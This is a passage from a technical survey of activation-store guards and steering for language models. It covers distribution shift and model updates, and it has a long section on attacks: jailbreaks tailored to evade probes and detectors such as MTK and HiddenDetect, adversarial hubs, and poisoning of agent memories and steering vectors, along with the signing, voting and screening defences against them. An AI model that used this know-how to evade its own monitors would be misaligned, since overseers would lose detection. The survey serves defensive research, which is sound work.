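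A shift like this can spoil the vote even if the activations still contain the right information. Suppose the activation of a long input is $q = b + u$, where $b$ is common to all long inputs and $u$ depends on what the text says. Cosine distance ranks keys $z$ of length one by

$$z \cdot q = z \cdot b + z \cdot u.$$

The term $z \cdot b$ is the same for every long input, so if $b$ is large, the same few entries are nearest regardless of the text's content.

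Length may not be the only reason for the shift. Similarity was even lower for medium inputs (0.18 with Qwen and 0.06 with Gemma) than for long ones, which a steady drift with length wouldn't produce. The short stored examples also came from just one of the benchmark's six sources, so the longer inputs probably differed in subject.

Truncation affects only the embedding vote. In the hallucination test, the question and answer come after the passage, and the embedding model's 256-token limit cut them off in over 60% of medium inputs and all long ones. But this vote was also near chance on short inputs, which weren't truncated, so removing the limit wouldn't make it useful for this task.

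Dilution occurs because the last token's activation has to represent thousands of tokens, so one harmful sentence may barely change it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated this effect from that of length itself. When they surrounded harmful passages with neutral Wikipedia text, the share that trained guard models detected fell from 76% to 25% as the input grew from about 250 to 32,000 words. When they filled the same length by repeating the harmful passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution caused most of the loss. In six guards that they examined more closely, the share of the last token's attention that went to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five.

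Long inputs are a problem for trained guards too. Even the most robust of the 15 guard configurations tested lost 15 percentage points, so replacing the store with a trained guard wouldn't necessarily help.

### Which repairs worked

Ronchetti tried several fixes that need no training. A single store can hold both short and long examples. Alternatively, the system can keep two stores, each with its own averages and layer weights, and choose between them by the input's token count. To counter dilution, it can also score the activation at every 256th token and average the two highest scores. This needs no extra pass through the model, because the model computes those activations anyway. The table gives the AUROC on inputs over 1,000 tokens.

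| Store and scoring | Harmful content, activations only | Harmful content, both votes | Hallucinations, activations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.721 | 0.556 |
| One mixed store | 0.672 | 0.876 | 0.570 |
| Separate short and long stores | 0.722 | 0.886 | 0.607 |
| Separate stores, scored every 256 tokens | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.562 |

For harmful content, the repairs more than made up for the loss. The combined score is lower in the last row than in the row above because the last row also uses a different embedding model, which did worse at this task. With separate stores, the original embedding model reached 0.894 by itself, better than any vote based on activations and slightly better than the two votes together. Ronchetti's results support adding long examples to the store, but they don't show that comparing activations works best for this task.

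None of the repairs worked for hallucinations in long inputs. Scoring every 256 tokens did worse than separate stores alone, because the answer comes at the end and the earlier activations can't reflect it. For medium inputs, the mixed store raised the AUROC from 0.710 to 0.853, but separate stores lowered it to 0.649. The long store held only examples of more than 512 tokens, yet the system used it for every input above 256. Ronchetti recommends separate stores by default, but operators who use them should include examples between 256 and 512 tokens.

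Scoring a text in pieces also makes false alarms more likely. If each harmless piece has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 25 pieces has a 2.5% chance of being blocked, and one of 4,000 pieces has a 98% chance. An operator therefore needs to set the threshold using ordinary long messages as well as short ones.

Google DeepMind faced this trade-off in building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks, and a probe with learned attention weights missed 88%. A version that took the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3% and flagged 1.2% of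 ordinary long prompts. Some versions that used the highest-scoring single tokens missed no attacks but flagged 44% or 82% of ordinary long prompts.

Training on long prompts also worked, with 1.3% of attacks missed, but it took 22 times as many resources. Adding 100 long prompts to a store takes far fewer resources, but Ronchetti's inputs were much shorter than these prompts.

### Length as a misleading clue

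Ronchetti cites *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) as evidence that activations drift with length, but that study doesn't measure this drift. It examines a related problem, in which a detector appears to recognise attacks but relies partly on the length of the text or its position in the conversation.

Kale and Vishwanath studied agents that read emails, files and other documents, some of which contained injected instructions. The usual test of a detector compares the moment just after the agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to seven numbers, four about the position in the conversation and three about the lengths of the texts. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the content or the model's activations, and 0.80 to 0.86 using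 position alone.

The researchers then gave linear probes on activations a harder test, using "clean twins", the same moments in the same tasks without the injection. In applications the probes had trained on, the usual kind of probe flagged 80% of these harmless twins (the median over six models). It also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. After they added twins, harmless notices and unformatted attacks to the training data and changed the classifier slightly, the rates fell to 17% and 11%.

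A store of activations could have the same fault. Customers who ask about doses may describe their symptoms first, so the pharmacy's medical examples might be longer than its refund examples. A long complaint about a late parcel could then match medical entries because of its length. To prevent this, staff could also store copies of some medical messages with the medical question removed, and label those copies "allowed".

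Kale and Vishwanath's results suggest that such pairs help more than extra examples chosen at random. With the classifier fixed, adding twins cut the false alarm rate on new twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless moments from other points in the conversations cut it only to 45%.

The improved probes were less reliable in applications they had not been trained on. They still flagged few twins, but at the default threshold they caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the usual probes. With a threshold chosen on the old applications, the improved probes, which use activations, caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while a classifier based on word counts caught 38%. When the researchers reset the threshold using ordinary traffic from the new application, the word-count classifier did better, catching 87% to the probes' 74%.

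### COBRAS: weaker steering where support is low

A steering system can also fail on unfamiliar inputs by changing answers that were already right. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* introduces COBRAS, a method that uses stored activations to decide which direction to steer and how far.

COBRAS stores activations from desired and undesired answers. It ignores their lengths, which vary little within a layer, and treats each activation as a point on a sphere. For the current activation $x$, it computes

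$$v(x) = \sum_i w_i^{+}\,\log_x(h_i^{+}) \;-\; \sum_j w_j^{-}\,\log_x(h_j^{-}),$$

where $h_i^{+}$ are the desired activations, $h_j^{-}$ are the undesired ones, and each set of weights adds up to one. The expression $\log_x(h)$ stands for an arrow that starts at $x$ and points along the surface towards $h$, with a length equal to the distance between them. The first sum pulls $x$ towards desired activations and the second pushes it away from undesired ones.

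Suppose $x$ is at 0° on a circle, the desired activations are at 30° and 50°, and the undesired ones are at −10° and −30°. With equal weights, the pull is 40° and the push is 20° in the same direction. COBRAS uses only the direction of the result. It sets the step length separately, making it shorter if $x$ already resembles the desired activations. It usually takes ten small steps and recomputes $v$ after each.

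The weights come from a Schrödinger bridge, the way of moving the undesired population onto the desired one that departs least from random diffusion. They depend on this plan and on how close each stored activation is to $x$. But the choice of weights made little difference on Llama-3.1-8B, where equal weights scored 62.9% on TruthfulQA and the full method scored 63.6%. One likely reason is that COBRAS measures closeness on a very broad scale, so closeness alone can give the nearest activation at most 1.65 times the weight of the farthest.

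The stored examples matter much more for the gate. COBRAS computes a support score for the prompt from its closeness to both populations and compares this with the scores of reference prompts of the intended kind. Let $r$ be the share of reference prompts that have better support than the new one. The gate is

$$g = \min\left\{1, \frac{1-r}{1-p}\right\},$$

where the operator chooses $p$. With $p = 0.9$, a prompt at $r = 0.95$ gets $g = 0.05/0.10 = 0.5$, so COBRAS steers at half strength. A prompt at $r = 0.9$ or below gets full strength, and a prompt with less support than every reference prompt gets none. DSEM's uncertainty weight lacks this property, because it depends on the spread of the distances instead of their size.

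The gate also weakens steering on some familiar prompts. Across familiar prompts, $r$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $g$ averages $p + (1-p)/2$, or 0.85 for $p = 0.7$. The measured average on TruthfulQA was 0.851.

### What the gates preserve and what they cost

COBRAS's main TruthfulQA results come from tests without a gate. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 43.0% to 68.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 36.9% to 66.4% on Mistral-7B, from 29.1% to 40.3% on Falcon-7B, and from 64.8% to 69.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. The best of seven competing methods came within 1.2 percentage points of COBRAS on every model except Llama.

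To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers kept the TruthfulQA examples in the store and gave the models math problems from GSM8K and exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. The table gives percentage scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The CAA method always adds the same vector.

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
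| CAA | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| CAA with kNN gate | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| COBRAS with kNN gate | 63.6 | 47.7 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS with support gate, p = 0.8 | 64.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |

Without a gate, COBRAS removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve these math problems, even though it adapts its direction to each activation. With either gate, the model scored close to its unsteered level. A gate also restored the model's scores under CAA, so an operator with a single fixed vector could benefit from storing examples just to control when to apply it.

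The kNN gate is simpler than the support gate and depends only on the distance $\rho$ from the prompt's activation to its 32nd nearest undesired activation:

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + (\rho/\rho_{\text{ref}})^{200}}.$$

The gate lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points across four steering methods. Its exponent of 200 makes it almost an on/off switch. Its value is 0.5 at the reference distance $\rho_{\text{ref}}$, 0.12 at a distance 1% greater, and 0.88 at a distance 1% smaller.

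This makes the reference distance hard to choose. The researchers set it at a percentile of the distances among the stored undesired activations. On Llama, moving it from the 98th percentile to the 99.5th raised the TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2% but lowered GSM8K from 47.5% to 11.6%. On Mistral, the 98th percentile closed the gate to most TruthfulQA questions as well, and the score was only 42.7%. Part of the problem is that the stored activations come from questions with answers, whereas the gate reads the activation at the end of a question. The support gate avoids this mismatch by using reference prompts without answers, and its effects changed more gradually with $p$.

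GSM8K and MMLU are fairly easy cases for a gate because their prompts included five worked examples, which made them look quite different from TruthfulQA's. The researchers also tested trivia questions and questions from Natural Questions, using the same instruction as for TruthfulQA. On Llama, with $p = 0.7$, the gate reduced steering to an average of 7% of full strength on GSM8K and to zero on MMLU, but only to 31% on the trivia questions and 50% on Natural Questions. With $p = 0.9$, accuracy on Natural Questions was 60.3%, compared with 67.1% without steering.

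A refund question about tablets would match the pharmacy's dosage examples even more closely. A support gate would probably stay open for it, since the gate only measures whether the store covers this kind of message. The pharmacy would need a labelled vote to determine whether the rule applies.

### Leaving the model alone or blocking

When support is low, COBRAS does not intervene. This protects the model's abilities but may let harm through. A filter can instead block any input it doesn't recognise, as the detector JailDAM did. This stops unfamiliar attacks but also blocks harmless requests. kNNGuard has no separate rule for unfamiliar inputs, so the outcome for a long message depends on which stored entries are nearest.

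When the method leaves the model alone, safety depends on the model's own training. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested how models handle harmful requests that are either stated outright or scattered in fragments through a text. Models avoided fulfilling the outright requests in 100% of cases with no surrounding text and 95% in 64k contexts. When they had to piece the request together from fragments, the figures were 55% and 42%.

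Long inputs can also make a model refuse more often. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that refusal rates shifted unpredictably as irrelevant text lengthened the input, with one model's rate rising to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. An operator who doesn't intervene on long inputs therefore can't assume the model will behave as it does on short ones.

Safety training protects the pharmacy even less, because an unsteered model may readily give a good answer to a dosage question. If the gate closes on a message in Polish, the ban on medical advice is not enforced for that message.

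The better default depends on how many unfamiliar messages break the rule. Suppose that 500 of the pharmacy's 10,000 daily messages have little support, and that 10 of those (2%) ask for medical advice. Blocking all 500 stops those 10 but needlessly refuses the other 490. If a missed medical question is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the 10 misses are as bad as 200 needless refusals, so leaving the model alone is better. Blocking becomes better once about 24 of the 500 are medical. Staff can't learn from the store how many unfamiliar messages are medical, so they would have to label a sample, which they could then add as entries.

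Kramár and colleagues also set an explicit balance between false alarms and misses. When choosing the probe's threshold, they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, because real attacks are rare. Their system accepts requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the uncertain ones to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for classification instead of applying a single default. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the error rate was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

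However, an unfamiliar input does not always get an uncertain score. The probes that missed 88% or more of long attacks gave them scores below the threshold, and a cascade passes on only inputs with scores in the middle range. Likewise, 13 neighbours can all agree even when they are far from the input. A system with a store can check the distance as well as the vote, and send the input to a second model or a member of staff if the neighbours are too far away or their vote is split.

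### When the model changes

The operator can also cause distribution shift. The keys in a store come from one set of weights. If the operator fine-tunes the model or moves to a new version, the queries come from different weights, and even a message identical to a stored one may no longer match its entry.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured this effect on linear probes. He trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and requests that the model should refuse. He then updated the models and applied the old probes to the new activations. Some updates quantized the model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory, and others fine-tuned it with LoRA.

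Quantization did little damage to the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, and no probe fell below 0.70. Drops of that size occurred in about 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning and in 54% after LoRA on a quantized model. In each of these fine-tuned groups, almost 14% of cases ended below 0.70. The results also varied by task. Across all updates, probes for personal data had a drop of that size in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that identify requests to refuse.

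A small drop in AUROC can come with a larger drop in detection at a strict threshold. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of other prompts, the share of high-stakes prompts that the probes detected fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

The information usually remained in the activations but moved. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the loss. Duan also realigned the new activations with the old ones without labels, which repaired all 111 failed cases he selected for the test. These results may not carry over exactly to a store, because a linear probe depends on one direction, while a lookup depends on distances across all of them. An operator can check the store directly by running the stored texts through the updated model and finding the old key nearest to each new activation. If many of the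 nearest keys belong to a different entry, the keys are out of date.

The operator can then re-encode the store, using the new activations as the keys. The operator also needs to recalculate the averages, standard deviations, layer weights and thresholds. At kNNGuard's speed of 47 milliseconds per prompt, re-encoding its 100 prompts would take about 5 seconds, and SALLIE's 65,000 examples would take about 50 minutes.

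Labels and words can stay as they are, but steering vectors are specific to the old model's activations, so the operator has to recompute DSEM's differences and retrain the vectors in GRACE and TASK. Some entries may also have become unnecessary. For example, the operator can delete a GRACE entry that corrects a mistake the new model doesn't make.

Whether a re-encoded store works as well as the old one depends on whether the two models arrange the same examples in similar ways. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, provide evidence that models often do. They describe each input by its angular distances to a fixed set of anchor examples, usually 300. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring these distances, so each input has one distance per anchor even when models differ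 in the number or width of their layers. They trained a linear probe on these distances in one model and applied it unchanged to another, after running the anchors through the second model without labels.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' AUROC above chance. For a probe that scores 0.90 on its own model, keeping 85% of the 0.40 above chance means scoring 0.84 after transfer. Results varied by task. For predicting the correct answer to two-choice questions, transfer lowered the AUROC only from 0.962 to 0.959 on MMLU, but from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA. Bakker and Louizos also found that transfer could fail even when the new model's activations clearly contained the relevant information. An operator should therefore test a re-encoded store on labelled messages before relying on it.

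Re-encoding also requires the original texts. If the pharmacy stored a customer's preferences as activations and deleted what she wrote, it can't compute new keys or values when the model changes. It has to try to realign the old vectors or ask her again.

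## Experiments with poisoned entries and adversarial inputs

The inputs in the previous tests were unfamiliar by accident, whereas an attacker chooses inputs or entries to produce a particular result. The possible damage depends on what the attacker can access.

### What an attacker needs and wants

An attacker with write access to the store can add entries directly and may be able to alter or delete existing ones. A misconfigured database can be enough to give this access. The attack succeeds if later lookups for other people's messages return what the attacker wants. In the pharmacy chain's store, the attacker might want dosage questions to return the label "allowed". The attacker might also want refund questions to return the label "medical", which would make the service useless without releasing any medical advice.

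A contributor supplies material that the operator or an automatic process turns into entries, but has no direct access to the store. Contributors include customers whose conversations the pharmacy stores, people who write web pages that an agent reads, and people who publish example sets for steering. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides a successful attack into three steps: the system writes an entry, the entry contains what the attacker intended, and a later query retrieves it.

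A sender can only write messages to the running system. The attack succeeds if the activation of a forbidden request is close to the wrong entries and the model then gives the forbidden answer. The effect usually ends with that conversation, but if the system stores the conversation, the sender is also a contributor.

Researchers often assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, the entries and the threshold. This assumption can be realistic. Azov and colleagues note that SALLIE applies directly only to open models that the operator runs, because it needs access to activations. An attacker can download the same model. SALLIE's malicious examples also come from public benchmarks, so an outsider could assemble a similar store.

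### Deep k-Nearest Neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed activation lookup as a defence against small, deliberate changes to images that mislead image classifiers. At each layer, the method (DkNN) finds the 75 training images with the nearest activations and counts those whose labels disagree with the prediction. The prediction's credibility is the share of a separate set of calibration images with at least as much disagreement. For example, if 40 of 750 calibration images had that much, credibility would be about 0.05.

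The idea was that an altered image might have neighbours with the wrong label in the last layer, while its neighbours in earlier layers would still have the right label and expose the change. This worked well against some existing attacks. On handwritten digits, one attack cut the plain network's accuracy to 0.7%, while DkNN still classified 94.4% correctly. Against another attack, DkNN classified only 16.8% correctly, though most of its wrong predictions had low credibility.

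Papernot and McDaniel also tested DkNN against an attacker who knew about it and altered an image so that its first-layer activation resembled that of an image from another class. The attack misled DkNN on 19.6% of the digits and 70.0% of photographs of house numbers. They argued that the images that misled DkNN had also become ambiguous to people.

A year later, *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) showed that this test had been too weak. Its attack took account of many neighbours at every layer, which is closer to what decides the vote. With changes to each pixel limited to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new attack lowered DkNN's accuracy on digits from 98.83% to 17.44%, while the earlier attack lowered it only to 88.91%. With a limit of 0.3, the new attack lowered accuracy to zero.

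Credibility caught many of these images, but rejecting every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 lowered accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.15%. This threshold still let through 28% of the successful attacks at the 0.2 limit and 43% at the 0.3 limit, even though Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed their attack to raise credibility.

kNNGuard and SALLIE also combine votes from several layers, but they have no separate check for disagreement between layers. They may therefore notice less than DkNN did. On the other hand, an attacker has less freedom with text, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can.

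### Language-model detectors that the attacker knows

This restriction has not protected recent detectors well. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four existing detectors and their own, MTK, against harmful prompts that an attacker had tailored to each detector. They set thresholds to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, in percent.

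| Detector | What it reads | Ordinary attacks detected | Tailored attacks detected | Tailored attacks that worked undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity of activations to a refusal direction | 83 | 4 | 78 |
| SaP | Whether an activation lies in a learned safe region | 73 | 0 | 62 |
| HSF | Last-layer activations, using a small classifier | 38 | 28 | 48 |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 71 | 12 | 50 |
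| MTK | Ranks of stored neighbours at every layer | 95 | 76 | 17 |

On Vicuna-7B, the four existing detectors caught none of the attacks tailored to them, while MTK caught 85%.

MTK is the only one of the five that looks up stored activations. Its store holds 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. This average is 5.5 if they are the ten nearest entries overall, and at least 15.5 if ten malicious entries lie closer. An anomaly detector trained on harmless prompts then checks the average ranks from all layers. Jailbreaks stand out because they tend to lie near malicious entries at some layers and harmless ones at others.

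Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't optimise them directly and has to optimise a smoother substitute. This may explain MTK's better results, but it is also a reason for caution, because DkNN looked fairly robust until Sitawarin and Wagner found a better substitute for its vote. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues devised all three attacks on MTK themselves. In the worst of 27 settings, 19% of attempts succeeded undetected.

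In one of these attacks, putting more weight on looking harmless made the jailbreak fail completely. The pharmacy couldn't rely on this conflict between looking harmless and jailbreaking the model, because its model may readily answer a dosage question once the message gets past the lookup.

Probes have similar weaknesses. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe on one layer of Qwen3-4B detected every ordinary prompt injection at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, but it detected 48% of injections designed to lower its score. A separate text classifier, which the attack didn't target, detected 63% of the ordinary injections and 60% of the adversarial ones. Using two unrelated detectors may therefore help, although an attacker who knows about both could target both.

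*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that read activations as the model begins its reply. On Llama, the probe caught 65% of attacks selected for their low probe scores, and 30% of attempts still succeeded. On Mistral, the probe detected none of the attacks designed to avoid it. In another test, the Llama probe stopped every attack but also every harmless reply with the same kind of opening, because it was reacting to the format. Tests against attackers therefore need harmless controls in the same format as the attacks.

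### Deliberate hubs

An attacker who can add an entry usually wants many queries to retrieve it. Some entries, called hubs, match many queries by chance, and an attacker can create much stronger ones. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) studied systems that find images by comparing their vectors with those of text captions. They altered one image using only 100 random queries, and it became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

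They also made hubs that appeared only for queries about a chosen concept. Methods for reducing natural hubness didn't work against these. In the pharmacy's store, such a hub might affect only questions about one medicine and go unnoticed in overall statistics.

It is uncertain how strong such hubs could be in a store of language-model activations. A contributor has to find a text whose activation lies in the right place, but an attacker with write access can choose the vector freely, which gives more control than altering an image does. Unless the operator scales all keys to length one, a key at the centre is also closer to queries than a typical key is. In the earlier example with 2,560 dimensions, its average distance from a query would be 50.6 instead of 71.6. The program should compute every key itself from the submitted text rather than accept vectors from outside.

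### Poisoned memories and example sets

Most poisoning experiments in 2026 concern agents that store text. Dash and colleagues identify four ways outside material can enter an agent's memory. The material may contain an instruction to remember something, or the agent may save it while following a standing instruction to keep whatever seems relevant, summarising a long conversation to free up space, or turning a completed task into a reusable procedure. Attacks that used only outside material, such as web pages and emails, succeeded about 50% of the time on average across two agent systems. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were more vulnerable.

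Defences against prompt injection only partly covered these attacks, because some poisoned material contains no instruction. For example, a false statement about company policy can look like a useful fact.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed one poisoned passage in an agent's input and followed its effects through later tasks. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Rewriting the poison to suit each memory system increased its success by about 2% to 31%. Sometimes the original entry stayed in the store and kept resurfacing. In other cases, the agent acted on it and recorded the result, which created new poisoned entries. Deleting the original might therefore not be enough.

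Attackers can get entries into an activation store the same way they get them into an agent's memory. If the pharmacy turns conversations into entries automatically, customers can influence the store's keys and perhaps its labels. One false label has less influence than one false passage in an agent's memory, because the label is only one vote among 13, while the agent may believe the passage and base its answer on it. Steering vectors are harder to inspect than passages or labels. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, showed that poisoned example sets can yield steering vectors that seem to work normally but weaken a model's refusals.

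A defence can also learn a harmful rule from a genuine incident. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found this in a system that correctly recognised an attack and then refused similar legitimate requests.

### Control over writing and provenance

In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) tests a defence for text memories that begins by controlling who may write to them. A server uses a secret key to sign each legitimate entry's content, session and time, and lookup ignores any entry without a matching signature. The tests used an imaginary company's assistant, 15 questions about company policy, and false policies planted by an attacker. Unsigned entries succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases with no defence, in 87% to 100% with a filter that checked keywords, wording and meaning, and in none when signatures were required.

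This guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't have the secret key and that every legitimate write goes through the signing server. In an activation store, the signature should cover the key, the value, the label and the model version. If it covered only the original text, an attacker could replace the vector without changing the text. When the operator updates the model and recomputes the keys, the server has to sign the entries again.

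A signature can confirm an entry's provenance, the record of where it came from, but it doesn't show that the entry is safe. If a customer plants a false claim in a conversation and the agent saves it, the server signs it like any other memory. Aidakhmetov and colleagues similarly point out that a certificate can prove a steering vector was computed correctly from the published examples, but the examples may be poisoned. Provenance is still useful after an attack, because an operator who finds one bad entry can look for others from the same source.

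Sharma goes further and states a theorem that no fixed filter can guarantee safety by judging content alone. This can't hold for all filters as stated, because a filter that rejected every entry would be safe, though useless. The proof relies on attackers being able to write fluent text close in meaning to any query, so it shows only that filters based on similarity or wording can be defeated.

### The certified part of SMSR

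SMSR's second part deals with attackers whose entries have valid signatures. It retrieves $m$ candidates, usually 20, instead of the $k = 5$ that normally go in the prompt. It then draws five of them at random, has the model answer from those alone, and does this five times. A second model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and SMSR returns an answer with the most common label.

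If $t$ of the candidates are malicious, a random draw avoids all of them with probability

$$p = \binom{m-t}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}.$$

With one malicious entry among 20, $p$ is 0.75. Sharma assumes the worst, that every draw containing a malicious entry gives a malicious answer. Three or more of the five draws then have to contain it for the attack to win, and the probability of this is

$$\delta = \sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(1-p)^i\,p^{5-i} = 0.104.$$

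The table compares this limit with the measured success rate of attacks, in percent. The first two rows come from a small store with 10 legitimate entries, and the others from one with 20. The third row is for the larger store without a defence, for which Sharma didn't give a separate figure.

| Attack | Candidates | Success without defence | Success with SMSR | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
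| One signed false entry | 11 | 93.3 | 37.8 | 41.5 |
| Three signed false entries | 13 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| One signed false entry | 20 | – | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| One false entry saved by the agent after a conversation | 20 | 65.3 | 5.3 | 10.4 |

The guarantee depends heavily on the number of malicious candidates. If two of the 20 candidates are malicious, the limit rises to 40%, and if three are, it rises to 68%. Keeping it at 10% or less requires 21 candidates if one is malicious, 39 if two are and 57 if three are. Sharma suggests limiting how many entries each user can create and rejecting near-duplicates. An attacker who used many accounts and varied the wording might get around both measures.

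The vote also needs a judge that can tell correct answers from malicious ones. The test scenarios specified both, but a pharmacy wouldn't know in advance what lie an attacker had planted. If a judge could reliably recognise malicious answers, it could discard them, and there would be little need for a vote.

The proof also assumes that malicious answers need a majority to win, but SMSR picks the most common of three labels. With five draws, two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones if the fifth is neither. With seven draws, three malicious answers can beat two correct answers and two that are neither. This raises the limit for seven draws from the 7.1% that Sharma gives to 24%. SMSR would match the proof if it required more than half of the draws to agree and otherwise declined to answer.

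SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one and lowers the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%. Sharma compared it with a simpler check in the style of A-MemGuard, an earlier defence. In this check, the model answers with and without memory, and the memory is discarded if the two answers differ. Attacks succeeded in 3.8% of cases with this check and 8.0% with SMSR. Sharma calls the two comparable because their confidence intervals overlap, but a direct test with 450 trials each favours the simpler check, assuming the trials are independent. But the simpler check offers no guarantee, and it may discard correct company facts that the model couldn't know without its memory.

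### Limits on one entry's influence

For a store of labels, an ordinary vote gives better protection than SMSR's random draws. The voting certificate guarantees that a unanimous vote among 13 neighbours will withstand six hostile entries, whereas SMSR can fail with one because it has to allow for a single false passage deciding a whole answer. The comparison assumes that votes are unweighted or have suitably capped weights, which is not the case in kNNGuard.

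A store of steering vectors is closer to a text memory, since every retrieved vector affects the reply. If a system averages $K$ vectors, none longer than $L$, replacing one of them moves the average by at most

$$\frac{2L}{K}.$$

With nine vectors, this is 22% of $L$. Without a limit on length, one very long vector can outweigh the other eight. The operator should therefore cap the length of every stored vector and, in a system like GRACE, the radius within which an entry applies. The length cap limits how far the activation moves, but a small move in a sensitive direction may still have a large effect on the text.

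Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested a defence against one such direction. They removed from each steering vector $v$ the part that lies along the direction $r$ associated with refusal:

$$v' = v - \frac{v\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,r.$$

This undid about 82% of the increase in harmful answers without reducing the vectors' intended effect. The pharmacy would have to adapt it, because its vectors are supposed to make the model decline medical questions. It could remove only the part of its vectors that points away from refusal.

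### Screening and repair

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes a tool that scans a store for deliberate hubs so the operator can remove them. Because a hub can target one subject, the pharmacy should run recent customer messages as queries and count how often each entry appears in the neighbour lists, with separate counts for refunds, deliveries and each common medicine.

Entries can also be screened before they reach the store. Noor and Jiang tested each new security rule on invented legitimate requests and had a model narrow any rule that was too broad. Of 25 rules, 15 were acceptable from the start, nine became acceptable after narrowing and one remained too broad. A similar check for an activation store could add each new entry to a copy of the store and count how many decisions on ordinary messages change. This would be especially useful against needless refusals. Noor and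 Jiang cite results for Membrane, another defence that learns from examples, in which poisoning 20% of its memory raised successful attacks only from 2.1% to 2.5% but false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%.

If a suspicious entry is already in the store, the operator can reduce its weight instead of deleting it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, do this automatically with a method called DREAM. It adds a little random noise to each stored vector and computes

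$$R = s + \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{s-c}{\tau}\right) + e^{2(s-1)},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the vector and its noisy copy, $c$ is the similarity between the noisy copy and the average of the store, and $\tau$ is a constant. Entries with unusually low $R$ gradually lose weight in later searches, while useful entries with normal scores regain it. The method assumes that only a small share of the entries are malicious. In tests on an agent that handles medical records, it reduced the success of one kind of poisoning by more than 95%.

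DREAM works on stored vectors, so an operator could apply it to activations with almost no changes. But its three terms are less independent than they seem. The last term depends only on $s$, and if all vectors have the same length, noise of a given strength changes $s$ by nearly the same amount for every entry. Most of the variation in $R$ then comes from $c$, and the entries nearest the average get the lowest scores. This could catch hubs near the centre, but it could also suppress ordinary messages there. The pharmacy should check which entries lose weight before trusting the repair.

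### Combinations without a test

SALLIE's main evaluation tests neither a poisoned store nor an attacker who knows the detector. MTK was tested against informed senders, but with a clean store. No published experiment appears to test signatures, capped votes and screening together against an attacker who poisons a store of language-model activations. SMSR's random draws also seem untested on steering vectors, where they might be more useful than for labels.

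Another gap in the experiments is attacks on the gates that control steering. COBRAS and K-CAST use stored activations to decide whether to steer or in which direction, so a sender might try to prevent steering or reverse its direction instead of evading a filter. The tests on unfamiliar inputs don't measure this because nobody chose those inputs to mislead the gate.

An attacker could also contribute entries and send messages that match them. Ordinary customers might never retrieve such entries, so a hub count based on their messages would look normal. With an unweighted vote, the attacker would still have to place several entries close together, and a check for near-duplicate keys might detect them. A test of this attack would have to give the attacker control of both the entries and the later messages, whereas most of the experiments above vary only one.

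## Measurements of tracing, updating, deleting and cost

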